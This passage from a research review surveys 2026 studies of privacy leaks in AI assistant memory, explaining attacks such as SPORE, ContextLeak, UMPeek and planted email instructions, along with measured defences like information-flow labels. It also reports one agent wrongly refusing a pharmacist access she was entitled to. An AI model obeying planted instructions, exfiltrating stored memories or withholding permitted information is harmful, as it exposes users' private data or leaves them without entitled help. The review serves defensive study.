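| One agent | 36.8% | All, by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Agents messaging directly | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The one-agent design counts as exposing everything because all users talk to the same agent, which knows everything. Dividing the information among agents reduced leaks, but largely because they shared less of everything, including facts they needed for the decision. The lowest rate for inappropriate facts was 9.2%, from GPT-5.6 Sol with direct messaging, and that system gathered only 53.9% of the required facts. Depending on the model and design, 79.6% to 100% of runs either leaked something or missed a required fact.

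The method raises the leak rates because Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, and because they checked what the agent gathered for its decision and the messages between agents as well as the final answer. The labels are also open to some dispute, since human annotators agreed with the benchmark on what was appropriate in 86.5% of cases and on who could know it in 80.6%.

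When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it wrongly used 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, 42.9% of those that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. Ruth's note contains this last kind of detail, because the assistant needs to know when she is busy and the same sentence also says why.

Memory made the agents more capable but gave them another way to leak facts. In another test with GPT-5.6 Sol and direct messaging, the researchers gave each agent a private store and access to a shared one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the required facts, depending on how strong the privacy instruction was. They also leaked less through messages because they sent fewer of them. But they wrote facts into the shared store, where other users' agents could read them, and the rate of exposure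 to the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%.

A fixed rule in software could prevent much of that exposure, because who may see a fact is already known when the agent saves it. Inappropriate use of a fact is harder to prevent, since a list of permitted people can't settle whether a decision about workload should take someone's illness into account. It therefore makes sense to apply the fixed rule first and let the model choose only among the memories that pass. Low leak rates in a test are a poor reason to skip the rule. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared among synthetic users, measured little leakage but still warns against deploying shared memory without access control.

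### When someone loses access

An agent may keep following permissions that have since changed. For example, a patient might let her daughter see her test results and later withdraw that permission. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that many people share, includes changes like this. Its 91 long episodes take place in hospitals, offices, universities and households, and involve an average of about 13 people each. Facts, permissions and deletion requests arrive in ordinary language during the episode, so the agent has to notice when a rule has changed. The benchmark pauses at 2,218 points to have one of the people ask a question.

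The agent receives a written access policy and the identity of the person asking. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 with two kinds of retrieval. Plain retrieval searched earlier turns by similarity. Policy-aware retrieval also filtered the results using the access rules and information about the person asking.

| Setting | Forbidden requests that leaked (plain → policy-aware) | Legitimate requests answered properly (plain → policy-aware) |
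|---|---|---|
| Medical | 25.0% → 10.9% | 64.8% → 37.1% |
| Office | 29.8% → 19.9% | 74.0% → 76.0% |
| Education | 12.8% → 9.4% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| Household | 19.0% → 14.7% | 51.1% → 39.1% |

Policy-aware retrieval reduced leaks in every setting, but outside the office it also made the agent much less useful. In one medical case, an agent running on the weaker GPT-4o mini told a pharmacist that she couldn't access a medication card she was entitled to see. Giving the agent the whole conversation history instead of searching it usually gave the best overall balance between usefulness and preventing leaks. With the full history, an agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 91.4% of legitimate medical requests and leaked on 10.4% of forbidden ones, but it leaked on 33.9% of forbidden requests in the office.

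These leak rates combine withdrawn permissions with other kinds of overreach, so they don't measure how often an agent misses a withdrawal. A closer look at the medical episodes found that many failures came from requests that sounded partly legitimate. In one, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was the dermatology one or the one for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system chose to give a redacted answer, but the answer still confirmed that the chart was for the infection.

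A system with explicit permissions can handle a withdrawal more dependably, since the agent doesn't have to infer it from a conversation. In Liu's follow-up design, the software checks the current grants before every call to the model, so a withdrawal takes effect from the next call but can't remove a memory from a call already in progress. A summary written while a grant is in force could outlast the grant, so Liu's software doesn't let grants widen the audience for a new summary.

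### What caution costs

A recall policy is a check that can withhold a memory from the model after a search has found it. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful information such a policy withholds along with private information. In each of 729 tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna had a memory filled with facts about one user and was asked to write a message to somebody else. Each fact had a label stating whether it belonged in that message.

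Their policy had a language model examine each memory, pass on sensitive information only if the task clearly required it, and withhold it when in doubt. They tested the policy on MilaMem, their own prototype memory system. For comparison, the table includes HippoRAG, an existing system that scored well on ordinary memory tests.

| System | Tasks with a leak | Permitted facts included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
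|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.9% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| HippoRAG | 71.7% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with recall policy | 31.8% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The policy reduced the number of tasks with a leak from 420 to 232. It prevented about 357 forbidden disclosures but also about 119 permitted ones, a ratio of three to one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which facts are left out. Omitting a seat preference hardly matters, but omitting an allergy from a message to a caterer could matter more than several leaks.

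Without a policy, all five memory systems tested produced fewer messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than an agent with no memory (last column). With the policy, MilaMem did better than the agent without memory, but it still leaked something in nearly a third of its tasks. Unlike the audience rule, the policy depends on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. The test covers only one user's memory, so it doesn't show how the policy would work among colleagues.

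Part of the problem is that the policy, like the audience rule, handles each memory as a whole. If one entry contains a fact the landlord needs and another he shouldn't see, the policy must pass both or neither. Goel and colleagues suggest that a later version could remove one fact and pass on the rest. Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that this would help. In one family of their tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked substantially less when it received a version of each needed fact without the private detail, and a warning about what was private. They caution that this assumes someone has already worked out which details are private for the task. For some notes, that is easy to do when the assistant saves them. It could let the whole team see that Ruth is busy in the mornings, but let only Ruth see the reason.

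## What still leaks when each user's memory is isolated?

Neither memory isolation nor the audience rule restricts what the office assistant writes to an outside service. When it books Ruth's train, both checks pass because it uses her own memories and she is the only person in the chat, but it can still mention her dialysis in the booking request.

Programmers call the details in such a request the tool's arguments. A company might receive more information than it needs this way and ignore the excess, but a dishonest one can design its service to draw out as much as possible.

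### How a malicious tool can drain an isolated store

*Isolated but Exposed* (July 2026) presents an attack of this kind called SPORE. It exploits a common design in which the software searches the user's memory at every step, using the latest input as the query. After a tool call, the latest input is the tool's reply, so whoever runs the tool can influence which memories enter the context. For example, a reply about diabetes retrieves memories about diabetes.

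The attacker also needs the agent to send those memories back. Earlier attacks such as MEXTRA put the topic and the instruction to reveal memories in the same message. That works poorly through a tool, because the instruction's wording affects the embedding, so searches on different topics return many of the same records. SPORE sends the instruction first, and it stays in the agent's recent history. Later replies contain only topics, which the attacker picks to be far from the memories already collected. Each reply causes the agent to retrieve memories, which it passes to the tool as arguments of its next call.

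Agent frameworks usually cap tool calls at 5 to 20 per user request. SPORE gets around the cap by leaving an instruction that restarts the extraction during a later request.

The tests used a simulated user with 200 stored records and covered three models and three memory frameworks, changing one element at a time. In the main setting, the records came from medical consultations, the agent ran on GPT-5-mini and each search returned three records. SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records in this setting, while three earlier attacks, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 3.0% (MEXTRA), 12.5% and 30.0%. SPORE's rate was 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model. It fell to 55.0% with a memory framework that controls retrieval and summarises records.

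The 80.0% figure assumes a tool that the user needs all the time, such as web search. The paper calls this case "unlimited", which in the experiment meant 200 requests that called the tool. The table shows the results for fewer such requests.

| Requests that called the malicious tool | What the user did afterwards | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nothing more was necessary | 80.0% |
| 20 | Asked unrelated questions in the same sessions | 47.0% |
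| 5 | Asked unrelated questions in the same sessions | 25.0% |
| 1 | Asked unrelated questions in the same session | 14.0% |
| 1 | Made 200 everyday requests in new sessions | 76.5% |

In the last row, the restart instruction was in long-term memory, so one call did almost as much damage as 200. The everyday requests were close in topic to the stored instruction, which helped the search find it. When the requests were only loosely related to it, the rate was 42.0%.

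SPORE also worked on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory. It extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records there, depending on the platform and the pattern of use. If users sign in to the malicious service, the attacker can also use the sign-in to identify whose memories were extracted.

These results depend above all on automatic retrieval. If an agent searched memory only with the user's own words, a tool's reply couldn't influence the search. The attack also requires someone to install the malicious tool, which may look harmless at the time because its developer can later change the server's replies without touching anything on the agent's side. A user might well have noticed the attack, since only 61.5% of the user's requests received a proper answer in the main setting.

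SPORE works through a tool's replies, but a tool's description can cause a leak on the first call. Agents choose among tools by reading each one's name and a short description, which also explains what arguments to supply. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write descriptions that make an agent choose the tool and treat its own context as an input the tool needs to work properly. They tested the descriptions on 200 simulated users whose agents ran on a small open model, Qwen-3-8B. When the target was the conversation history, the agent chose the malicious tool for 89% of users and copied most of the history into the arguments.

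The attack succeeded less often against a commercial product. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available, picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tests, though it then gave that tool nearly all the information the attack sought. The main experiments targeted the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools, but did not include a memory store. Retrieved memories are in the same context, however, so a tool that receives a copy of the context could receive them too.

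### Oversharing without a malicious tool

When agents divide a task among themselves, their messages to one another may contain far more than the user sees. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, of which the task required three. *AgentLeak* counted a leak whenever any of the other fields appeared.

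Messages between agents leaked data in 68.8% of runs, and final answers did in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs the final answer was clean but an internal channel had leaked, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed the leak. Attacks made little difference, since the rate for messages was 69.3% in scenarios without an attack. The set-up mattered more, as the rate was only 28% to 35% in a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks.

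The five models date from the GPT-4o period. The standard is also strict, because a message between two agents in the same company counts as a leak even if no outsider reads it. Whether such a message does harm depends on who runs the other agent and who can read the logs. For Ruth, a message to a scheduling agent on her employer's server is less worrying than the same message to an agent run by the train company.

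Other intermediate outputs may be visible too, for example when an application displays the evidence it consulted or the request it sent to a tool. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such channels using a common method, CIPL, released in March. The study ran 30 attacks on a simulated tool workflow in each of five repetitions. Depending on the model, the arguments sent to the tool exposed at least one sensitive item in 27% to 100% of attempts. Removing the explicit request for the data while keeping the task lowered the rate to below 3%.

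That seems to conflict with another result from El Yagoubi and colleagues, whose agents put unneeded private data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of sampled scenarios. Half of AgentLeak's scenarios include an attack, which may explain part of the difference. Its agents also start with a long private record and have to pick a few fields from it, so they have much more to overshare. An assistant with years of memories about Ruth is probably closer to that situation.

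### Inferring a profile from ordinary choices

An agent can reveal what it remembers through its choices, even if its messages never mention the information. Suppose Ruth's assistant is making arrangements with a conference organiser. It picks an afternoon workshop for her, avoids Tuesday and Thursday mornings when scheduling a phone call, and orders her a low-potassium lunch. The organiser might guess from these choices that she has kidney disease.

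*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack based on this kind of guesswork. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a supplier, and sends only ordinary requests. UMPeek looks for a choice the agent made that the request left open, and guesses a reason for it, such as the user's dietary needs. It repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice, then sends a different kind of request that the agent should answer in a particular way if the guess is right. It accepts the guess only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

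The researchers scored the claims with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of true facts that the attacker found. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 with at most 16 follow-up requests, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier attack. Most of the advantage came from choosing each request based on the previous answers. In a smaller comparison, a fixed list with a similar number of requests scored 0.281, while the full method scored 0.651.

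UMPeek also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. It scored 0.500 with at most three requests, while the best earlier attack scored 0.180. The test used only 20 made-up facts per service, and the researchers first confirmed that the service had stored each one. The score therefore reflects how well an attacker can infer a stored fact, and gives little indication of how much of a whole store would leak.

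Checking each reply for private information doesn't stop this attack, because every reply may be harmless on its own. Against two defences of this type, UMPeek still reached about 65% and 90% of its undefended score after 16 follow-ups. A stronger defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without any memory of the user, and held back choices that revealed too much. It lowered UMPeek's score to 0.187, but the agent also did worse at its tasks, scoring 0.48 on a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the two weaker defences. This loss is difficult to avoid, because memory is meant to change the agent's choices, and the attacker uses those changes as evidence.

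### Sending a tool only the fields it needs

The most direct way to reduce leaks through tool arguments is to put less in them. A train booking needs two stations, a date, a time and a passenger's name. If the software accepts only those fields and checks each station against a list, it can block a diagnosis in the station field even if the model is tricked into writing one there. A free-text field for special requests would make such a leak possible again. The agent's owner has to set these limits, because a tool's developer normally decides which arguments the tool accepts, and a malicious developer would ask for plenty of text.

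Few measurements of this approach exist. The closest comes from El Yagoubi and colleagues, who tested a prototype filter that masked every private field a task didn't require. In 120 scenarios, the filter cut the leak rate on internal channels from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in cases where the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

The filter relied on experts' lists of the fields each task needed, which a real system would not have. It also covered messages between agents and writes to memory, not tool arguments, so its results are only indirect evidence about Ruth's train booking. A filter that only searches for patterns such as card numbers would do much worse, because 82% of the benchmark leaks analyzed involved rewording, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code.

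Telling the model to be careful is easier but less dependable. In a separate AgentLeak test, a privacy instruction reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks on internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A similar instruction helped more against SPORE. *Isolated but Exposed* reports that a ban on sending private data lowered extraction from 80.0% to 32.5%, which still gave the attacker 65 of the 200 records.

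SPORE recommends extending isolation from users to tools, but does not build or test this. The platform would sort memories by sensitivity and give each tool access only to those relevant to its purpose, so a weather service could never receive medical records such as Ruth's diagnosis. However, a health service that legitimately needs some medical memories could still try to collect the rest.

### Vetting tools

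An organisation can also try to keep malicious tools out by scanning their descriptions, but this worked poorly in tests by Jia and colleagues. They ran four scanners on 200 malicious and 200 ordinary tools. The scanners wrongly flagged at most 2% of the ordinary tools but missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones. One scanner designed specifically for agent tools caught none. The malicious descriptions contained no obvious commands and, like those of many honest tools, presented the extra data as necessary for accurate results.

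Inspecting a tool's code can also miss leaks, because the tool can collect data on its developer's server, where the organisation can't see the code. SPORE's malicious replies also come from the developer's server. A review at installation is therefore weak evidence of what the tool will do later. Vetting the supplier and installing fewer tools may be more useful than vetting the text, but none of these studies measured how much either would help.

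Another option is to have a language model check each tool reply as it arrives and neutralise any injected instructions it finds. In the SPORE experiments, this filter lowered SPORE's extraction rate from 80.0% to 54.0% and that of the strongest earlier attack from 30.0% to 10.0%. SPORE probably held up better because automated trial and error had found wording for it that gets past a model's safeguards.

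Developers can also train the model itself to resist injected instructions. Jia and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B with such training. Two chose the malicious tool in 6% of the conversation-history tests, compared with 67% for the original model, but were worse at filling in the arguments of ordinary tools. The third kept most of its ability but chose the malicious tool 68% of the time. The original model picked the right tool in only 18% of ordinary tasks, so this is weak evidence about the trade-off between resistance and ability in current models.

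### Retrieving fewer records

A model can't send a tool memories that aren't in its context, so returning fewer records per search limits both deliberate extraction and accidental oversharing. When each search returned six records, SPORE extracted 90.5% of a 200-record store. With two records per search, it extracted about 60%, or about 120 records. Changing this one setting helps, but it mostly slows the attack, and a tool that the user calls often has time to extract just as many records.

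Leakage doesn't always rise steadily with the number of records retrieved. When SPORE's restart instruction was itself a stored memory, extraction peaked at five records per search and dropped at six, apparently because the other records drew the model's attention away from the instruction. Huang and colleagues also found no steady rise when they varied the number of documents an agent retrieved. With one model, MiniMax-M2.5, going from two documents to four raised the share of attempts that leaked something from 95% to 100%, but lowered the share that leaked every retrieved document from 21% to 6%. Some of that drop is expected, because four documents are harder to reproduce in full than two.

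Neither study measured how much less useful the agent becomes when it retrieves fewer memories. An assistant that looks up only two memories may find Ruth's seat preference and her railcard but miss the mornings when she can't travel.

### Placeholders restored on the user's device

A system can also keep sensitive words off the agent's server. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model on the user's device to find private details in a message before it is sent. The device replaces each one with a labelled placeholder and keeps a private list of what the placeholders stand for. Ruth's note might reach the server as "HEALTH_1 on Tuesday and Thursday mornings". The server stores and searches that version, and when an answer contains the placeholder, the device puts the original word back.

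The label shows the server what kind of information is missing, and this matters a great deal. The researchers compared labelled placeholders with unlabelled ones and with permanently blanking out the text, using three existing memory systems and questions about what users had said. The table gives the share of correct answers on the researchers' own benchmark.

| Memory system | No protection | Labelled placeholders | Unlabelled placeholders | Text blanked out |
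|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

Across this benchmark and a second one, labelled placeholders lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, while blanking out the text lowered it by 8 to 42. Accuracy also depended on how well private details were detected, and with Mem0 it fell to 32.2% when GPT-5.2 picked them out instead of the specially trained model.

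The protection is less certain than the small loss of accuracy might suggest. Chen and colleagues measured how well their model detects private details but did not attack the finished system. The best version found roughly 87% of the private details in their benchmark, which is packed with them, and 95% in the other, where they are rarer. These recall scores include partial credit for near misses. Any details the model misses go to the server as plain text. On a data-centre chip, the model took about two seconds per message on the harder benchmark and under half a second on the other. A phone could be slower.

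Placeholders should also weaken an attack like SPORE, because a server that has never received the word "dialysis" can't pass it to a tool. However, the researchers tested question answering, not tool calls. To book a train for Ruth, something has to replace her placeholder with her real name before the request goes out. If the device automatically restored every placeholder in the request, it would give a malicious tool the details it had hidden from the server. The device would need its own rule about which fields each tool may receive.

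Placeholders also protect only what passes through the device. If the office assistant reads Ruth's mailbox directly from the mail server, it receives an email from her clinic unaltered. Placeholders wouldn't do much against UMPeek either, because MemPrivacy deliberately leaves general preferences and habits unchanged so that the agent can still use them, and those are often what the agent's choices reveal.

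## Can planted instructions be stopped from sending memories out later?

SPORE works only if someone installs a malicious tool, but a planted instruction can arrive by email. Suppose a stranger emails Ruth a message with a hidden instruction to forward whatever she says about her health. Ruth asks the assistant to go through her inbox, and it reads the email and saves the instruction to long-term memory. For weeks she asks only about budgets and train times, and nothing happens. Then she asks for help preparing for an appointment with her kidney specialist. The software retrieves the instruction along with her other notes, the model treats it as Ruth's request, and the assistant emails her words to the stranger.

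For a planted instruction to leak memories later, the assistant must read the untrusted text, store the instruction, retrieve it in a later session and send the data out. A defence has to block only one of these steps. An email assistant has to read email, so the practical choices are to stop it from storing the instruction, retrieving it or sending the data.

Filters on tool replies and training against injected instructions can both fail to stop a stored instruction, because it comes back as a memory. Software often places memories in the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the developer's instructions, and models learn to give that part the highest priority. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), a revised account of Trojan Hippo Bench, gives this as a reason to defend the memory system itself.

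### An email assistant and a hundred harmless sessions

The simulated assistant in the benchmark can read and search an inbox, and can send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker can only send it email, but knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory. Many real attackers would know less, so the results are closer to the worst case.

The researchers tested four types of memory:

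- A saved list holds notes that the model writes with a memory tool. The whole list enters every context.
- Mem0 uses a separate model to extract facts from each exchange, and a search returns the ten most relevant.
- A searchable archive cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters, and a search returns the eight most relevant.
- A running history keeps the full conversation in the context and drops the oldest text when space runs out.

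The attack email is triggered by one of five sensitive topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. An automated search tailored the email to each combination of topic, memory type and defence, and the researchers then tested each tailored email on four new cases. That makes 20 cases for each combination of memory type and defence, so a single successful attack changes the success rate by five percentage points.

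The assistant read the email once and then went through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user raised the sensitive topic. Even after 100 sessions, the attack on an undefended assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the memory type. The order of the harmless sessions mattered more than their number. Across 20 shuffled orders, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with the archive and 33 with the running history. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two defences could therefore be due to chance.

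### Four defences and their success rates

Two of the defences try to keep the instruction out of memory. In the first, the software stores only what the user types, because the assistant's replies and the tool results may quote the stranger's email. This doesn't suit the saved list, because the model writes those notes and an injected instruction can tell it what to write. In the second, the software stores nothing for the rest of a session once the assistant has opened the inbox. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* mentions this fix for SpAIware.

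Capping the length of each memory entry makes retrieval less useful to the attacker. The researchers set the limit at 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of a few successful attack emails they examined. A planted instruction must specify both when to act and what to do, and a short entry may have room for only one of these. The cap can't be applied to the running history because it has no separate entries.

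Software can stop planted instructions from sending memories out by labelling anything that may contain outside text as tainted, then refusing to send messages from any session that has touched it. This is a simple form of information-flow control.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions.

| Defence | Saved list | Mem0 | Archive | Running history |
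|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only user messages | n/a | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Store nothing after reading email | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Cap entries at 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | n/a |
| Label and block sending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap was the weakest defence because the attacker could write a shorter instruction. With the saved list it made no difference at all.

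With the two storage defences, at most two attacks in 20 succeeded. Some of these may not have depended on memory. An assistant with no long-term memory also leaked in one case of 20, perhaps because it reread the malicious email, which was still in the inbox. A rule about what to store can't prevent that, but labelling can, because it blocks sending once the assistant opens the inbox.

With only 20 cases, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%, so the zeros for storing nothing after reading email are weaker evidence than they look. The zeros for labelling follow from the rule.

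Without defences, the attack worked on GPT-5-mini in 15% to 85% of cases. Every defence reduced that to zero except the cap, with which the attack still worked in 15% of cases with the archive. The researchers didn't tailor attacks to the larger GPT-5, but the emails written for GPT-5-mini worked on it unchanged in 70% of cases with the archive and 35% with the running history.

### What each defence breaks

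Piet and colleagues also measured how well the assistant did seven kinds of ordinary task when nobody was attacking it. These are the success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the archive:

| Task | No defence | Only user messages | Nothing after email | 80-character cap | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall something from long ago | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
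| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that opened the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using a memory from a session that opened the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using a memory from a session that didn't | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
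| Arithmetic mean | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |
| Harmonic mean | 99% | 70% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*. The harmonic mean is *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ), or 0 if any of the rates is 0. It falls sharply when one kind of task does very badly, even if the rest are fine. Capping the length and storing only user messages both have an arithmetic mean of 89%, but the harmonic mean is 88% for the cap and 70% for storing only user messages. The cap does a little damage to several tasks, while storing only user messages nearly destroys one. With only her own messages stored, Ruth could no longer ask the assistant which hotel it had recommended last week.

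Under labelling, the arithmetic mean drops from 99% to 71% and the harmonic mean to 0, because the assistant can no longer read an email and answer it in the same session. For many people that is the main reason to have an email assistant. (A harmonic mean of 0 isn't always the fault of a defence. The running history scores 0 without one, since it had already dropped the oldest conversations.)

The 71% average may make labelling look better than it is. The researchers say the last task in the table also involves reading the inbox and then sending a reply, and they expected labelling to block it, but its measured rate is 100%. If the policy had blocked that task too, the average would be 56%.

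Storing nothing after reading email has the same two averages as labelling with this memory, but it breaks different tasks. Ruth could still dictate replies, but the assistant would forget anything she told it while her inbox was open. Which loss is worse depends on how she uses the assistant. The researchers found no public data on how people use such assistants, so they made up three sets of weights for the tasks. With these weights, labelling scores about 90% on the archive results for someone who mostly asks the assistant to recall things, and 72% for someone who mostly handles email. Storing only user messages scores roughly 87% and 90%. For a heavy email user, storing only user messages therefore keeps far more of the assistant's usefulness than labelling does, but it carries a small measured risk and offers no guarantee.

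### Why labelled data can't leave, and what the proof assumes

Information-flow control dates from the 1970s. In *Trojan Hippo* it has only two labels, U for untainted and T for tainted, and the software applies four rules:

1. A session starts as U. It becomes T when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a memory labelled T.
2. A session that has become T stays T until it ends.
3. Every new memory gets the label that its session has at that moment.
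4. The software blocks all sending while the session is T.

We can prove by contradiction that the attack must fail. Suppose it succeeded, and the assistant saved the instruction in session *τ*₁ and sent the data in session *τ*₂. The software allowed the sending, so *τ*₂ must have been U. But the assistant saved the instruction after reading the stranger's email, so *τ*₁ was T and the memory got the label T. The assistant had to retrieve that memory to follow the instruction in *τ*₂, which made *τ*₂ T as well. A session can't be both U and T, so the attack can't have succeeded.

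As with the audience rule, clever wording doesn't help the attacker. But the argument holds only if the software never loses a label and has a complete list of the tools that bring in outside text and the tools that can send data out. A designer who listed only "send", "reply" and "forward" as ways to send data out would have missed SpAIware's image channel.

The rules also make taint spread. An assistant that opens the inbox in most sessions labels most of its new memories T, and each of those memories blocks sending whenever a later search returns it. The problem is worse for the saved list because the whole list enters every context. A single T note would stop the assistant from sending anything in later sessions until someone removed the note.

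In the benchmark, a blocked attempt to send produces only an error message. A product could instead show Ruth the recipient and the full text and let her approve the message, which would restore the dictated replies. The defence would then depend on her reading each message properly, and the benchmark didn't test that.

### How a label gets lost

A label of this kind records where a memory came from, not whether it is true, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and one from the user may be wrong. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false memories planted in agents, points out that labelling is possible because the software doesn't have to judge the content. In the system it describes, a program that saves a memory can mark it as less trusted than the program itself, but never as more trusted.

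An untrusted instruction can become trusted when a trusted tool passes it on. Suppose the assistant trusts the finance team's document system, and that system has filed a copy of the stranger's email. If the software labels text only by the tool that delivered it, the instruction now counts as trusted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) demonstrates this with a small coding assistant that gives less weight to information from the web. A false claim from a web page that the project had switched databases never changed the assistant's answer, although it always fooled an ordinary memory system. When the same claim came through a trusted tool, it fooled the protected assistant every time. Passing the original label along with the text brought the rate back to zero. The researchers only simulated this in a controlled test, and they consider tracking labels through every intermediary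 the hardest part of their design. Their assistant also rejected a true correction because it came from a low-trust source.

Summarizing can remove the label that shows where a text came from, even with no tool in between. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested language models that condense an agent's notes. On one benchmark, 96% to 100% of the summaries made an outsider's text read like the user's own history, even where the attack seldom worked directly. In another test, with summaries by the small open model Qwen2.5-14B, attacks reached a 93% success rate.

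Defences that looked for suspicious wording did badly after this rewriting because it had removed that wording. The defence that worked ignored the text and used the platform's record of where each memory came from. It allowed risky actions that the user had confirmed, and the researchers saw no unauthorised actions with any of the models they tested. This gives some support to asking users to confirm risky actions instead of blocking them all.

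Coding agents also summarise long sessions to free up context, even without a memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced planted text through these summaries until released agents acted on it. Designers can add a check where a memory program chooses what to save, but a summariser has to process the whole conversation and loses the origin of each sentence in doing so.

*Trojan Hippo* labels whole sessions, which is crude but works fairly well here because any summary written in a tainted session is also labeled tainted, whatever it contains. Labeling individual sentences would block fewer harmless emails but give the software many more chances to lose a label. With either method, a job that merges old notes overnight has to label the result tainted if any of its sources was.

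Labels must also survive between sessions. NeuroTaint, a tracking system described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), saves its record of where information came from and restores it when the next session begins. In one example built on Mem0, an agent stores a document on day one and uses it in a report on day four. A tracker that started over each session would treat the stored document as the agent's own.

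### Saving a false memory and acting on it

A planted memory need not look like an instruction. It can pose as a fact about the user, such as a claim that Ruth always wants her exported files uploaded to a certain address. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study memories of this kind, which an attacker plants through a document that the user asks the assistant to read. They measured the links separately. The probability that the whole attack works is

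Pr[saved] × Pr[retrieved | saved] × Pr[acted on | retrieved]

A headline figure for one factor is a poor guide to the product. The paper's abstract gives write rates of up to 99.8% for GPT-5.5, but that figure measures how often the assistant saved false preferences and beliefs. For memories meant to make an agent do something later, the rate was 91.5%.

To test the later links, the researchers put the planted memories in the store themselves, so that even models that rarely saved them were fully tested. They then gave a simulated agent new tasks, half of them related to the planted memory. The table covers the memories meant to cause actions.

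| Model | Saved by the model itself | Saved by a separate memory program | Acted on, related task | Acted on, unrelated task | Whole chain, related task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% | 13% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% | 17% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% | 12% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 11% | not given |
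| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% | 6% | 3% |

(The last column comes from a separate calculation with somewhat different write rates, so it isn't the product of the others.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why the rates of saving planted memories and acting on them should be kept separate. It hardly ever saved a planted memory, which kept the success rate of the whole attack chain at 3%. But once one was stored, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Its protection came almost entirely from not saving these memories, so an attacker who found another way to write to its memory would have met much less resistance.

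The whole chain succeeded at most 5% of the time for unrelated tasks. Models mostly followed a planted memory when it looked like useful background for the task, and a request to forward health details fits naturally into a conversation about health.

Memories designed to make agents send out private data were among the harder ones to plant, but once planted they were the most likely to work. Agents acted on them in 44% to 67% of tasks, counting related and unrelated tasks together, compared with 33% to 53% for all planted actions.

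The researchers also took some attacks that had succeeded in the main tests and tried them by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude's result doesn't contradict its 6.5% because these attacks had already worked.

### Warnings that make a model save less

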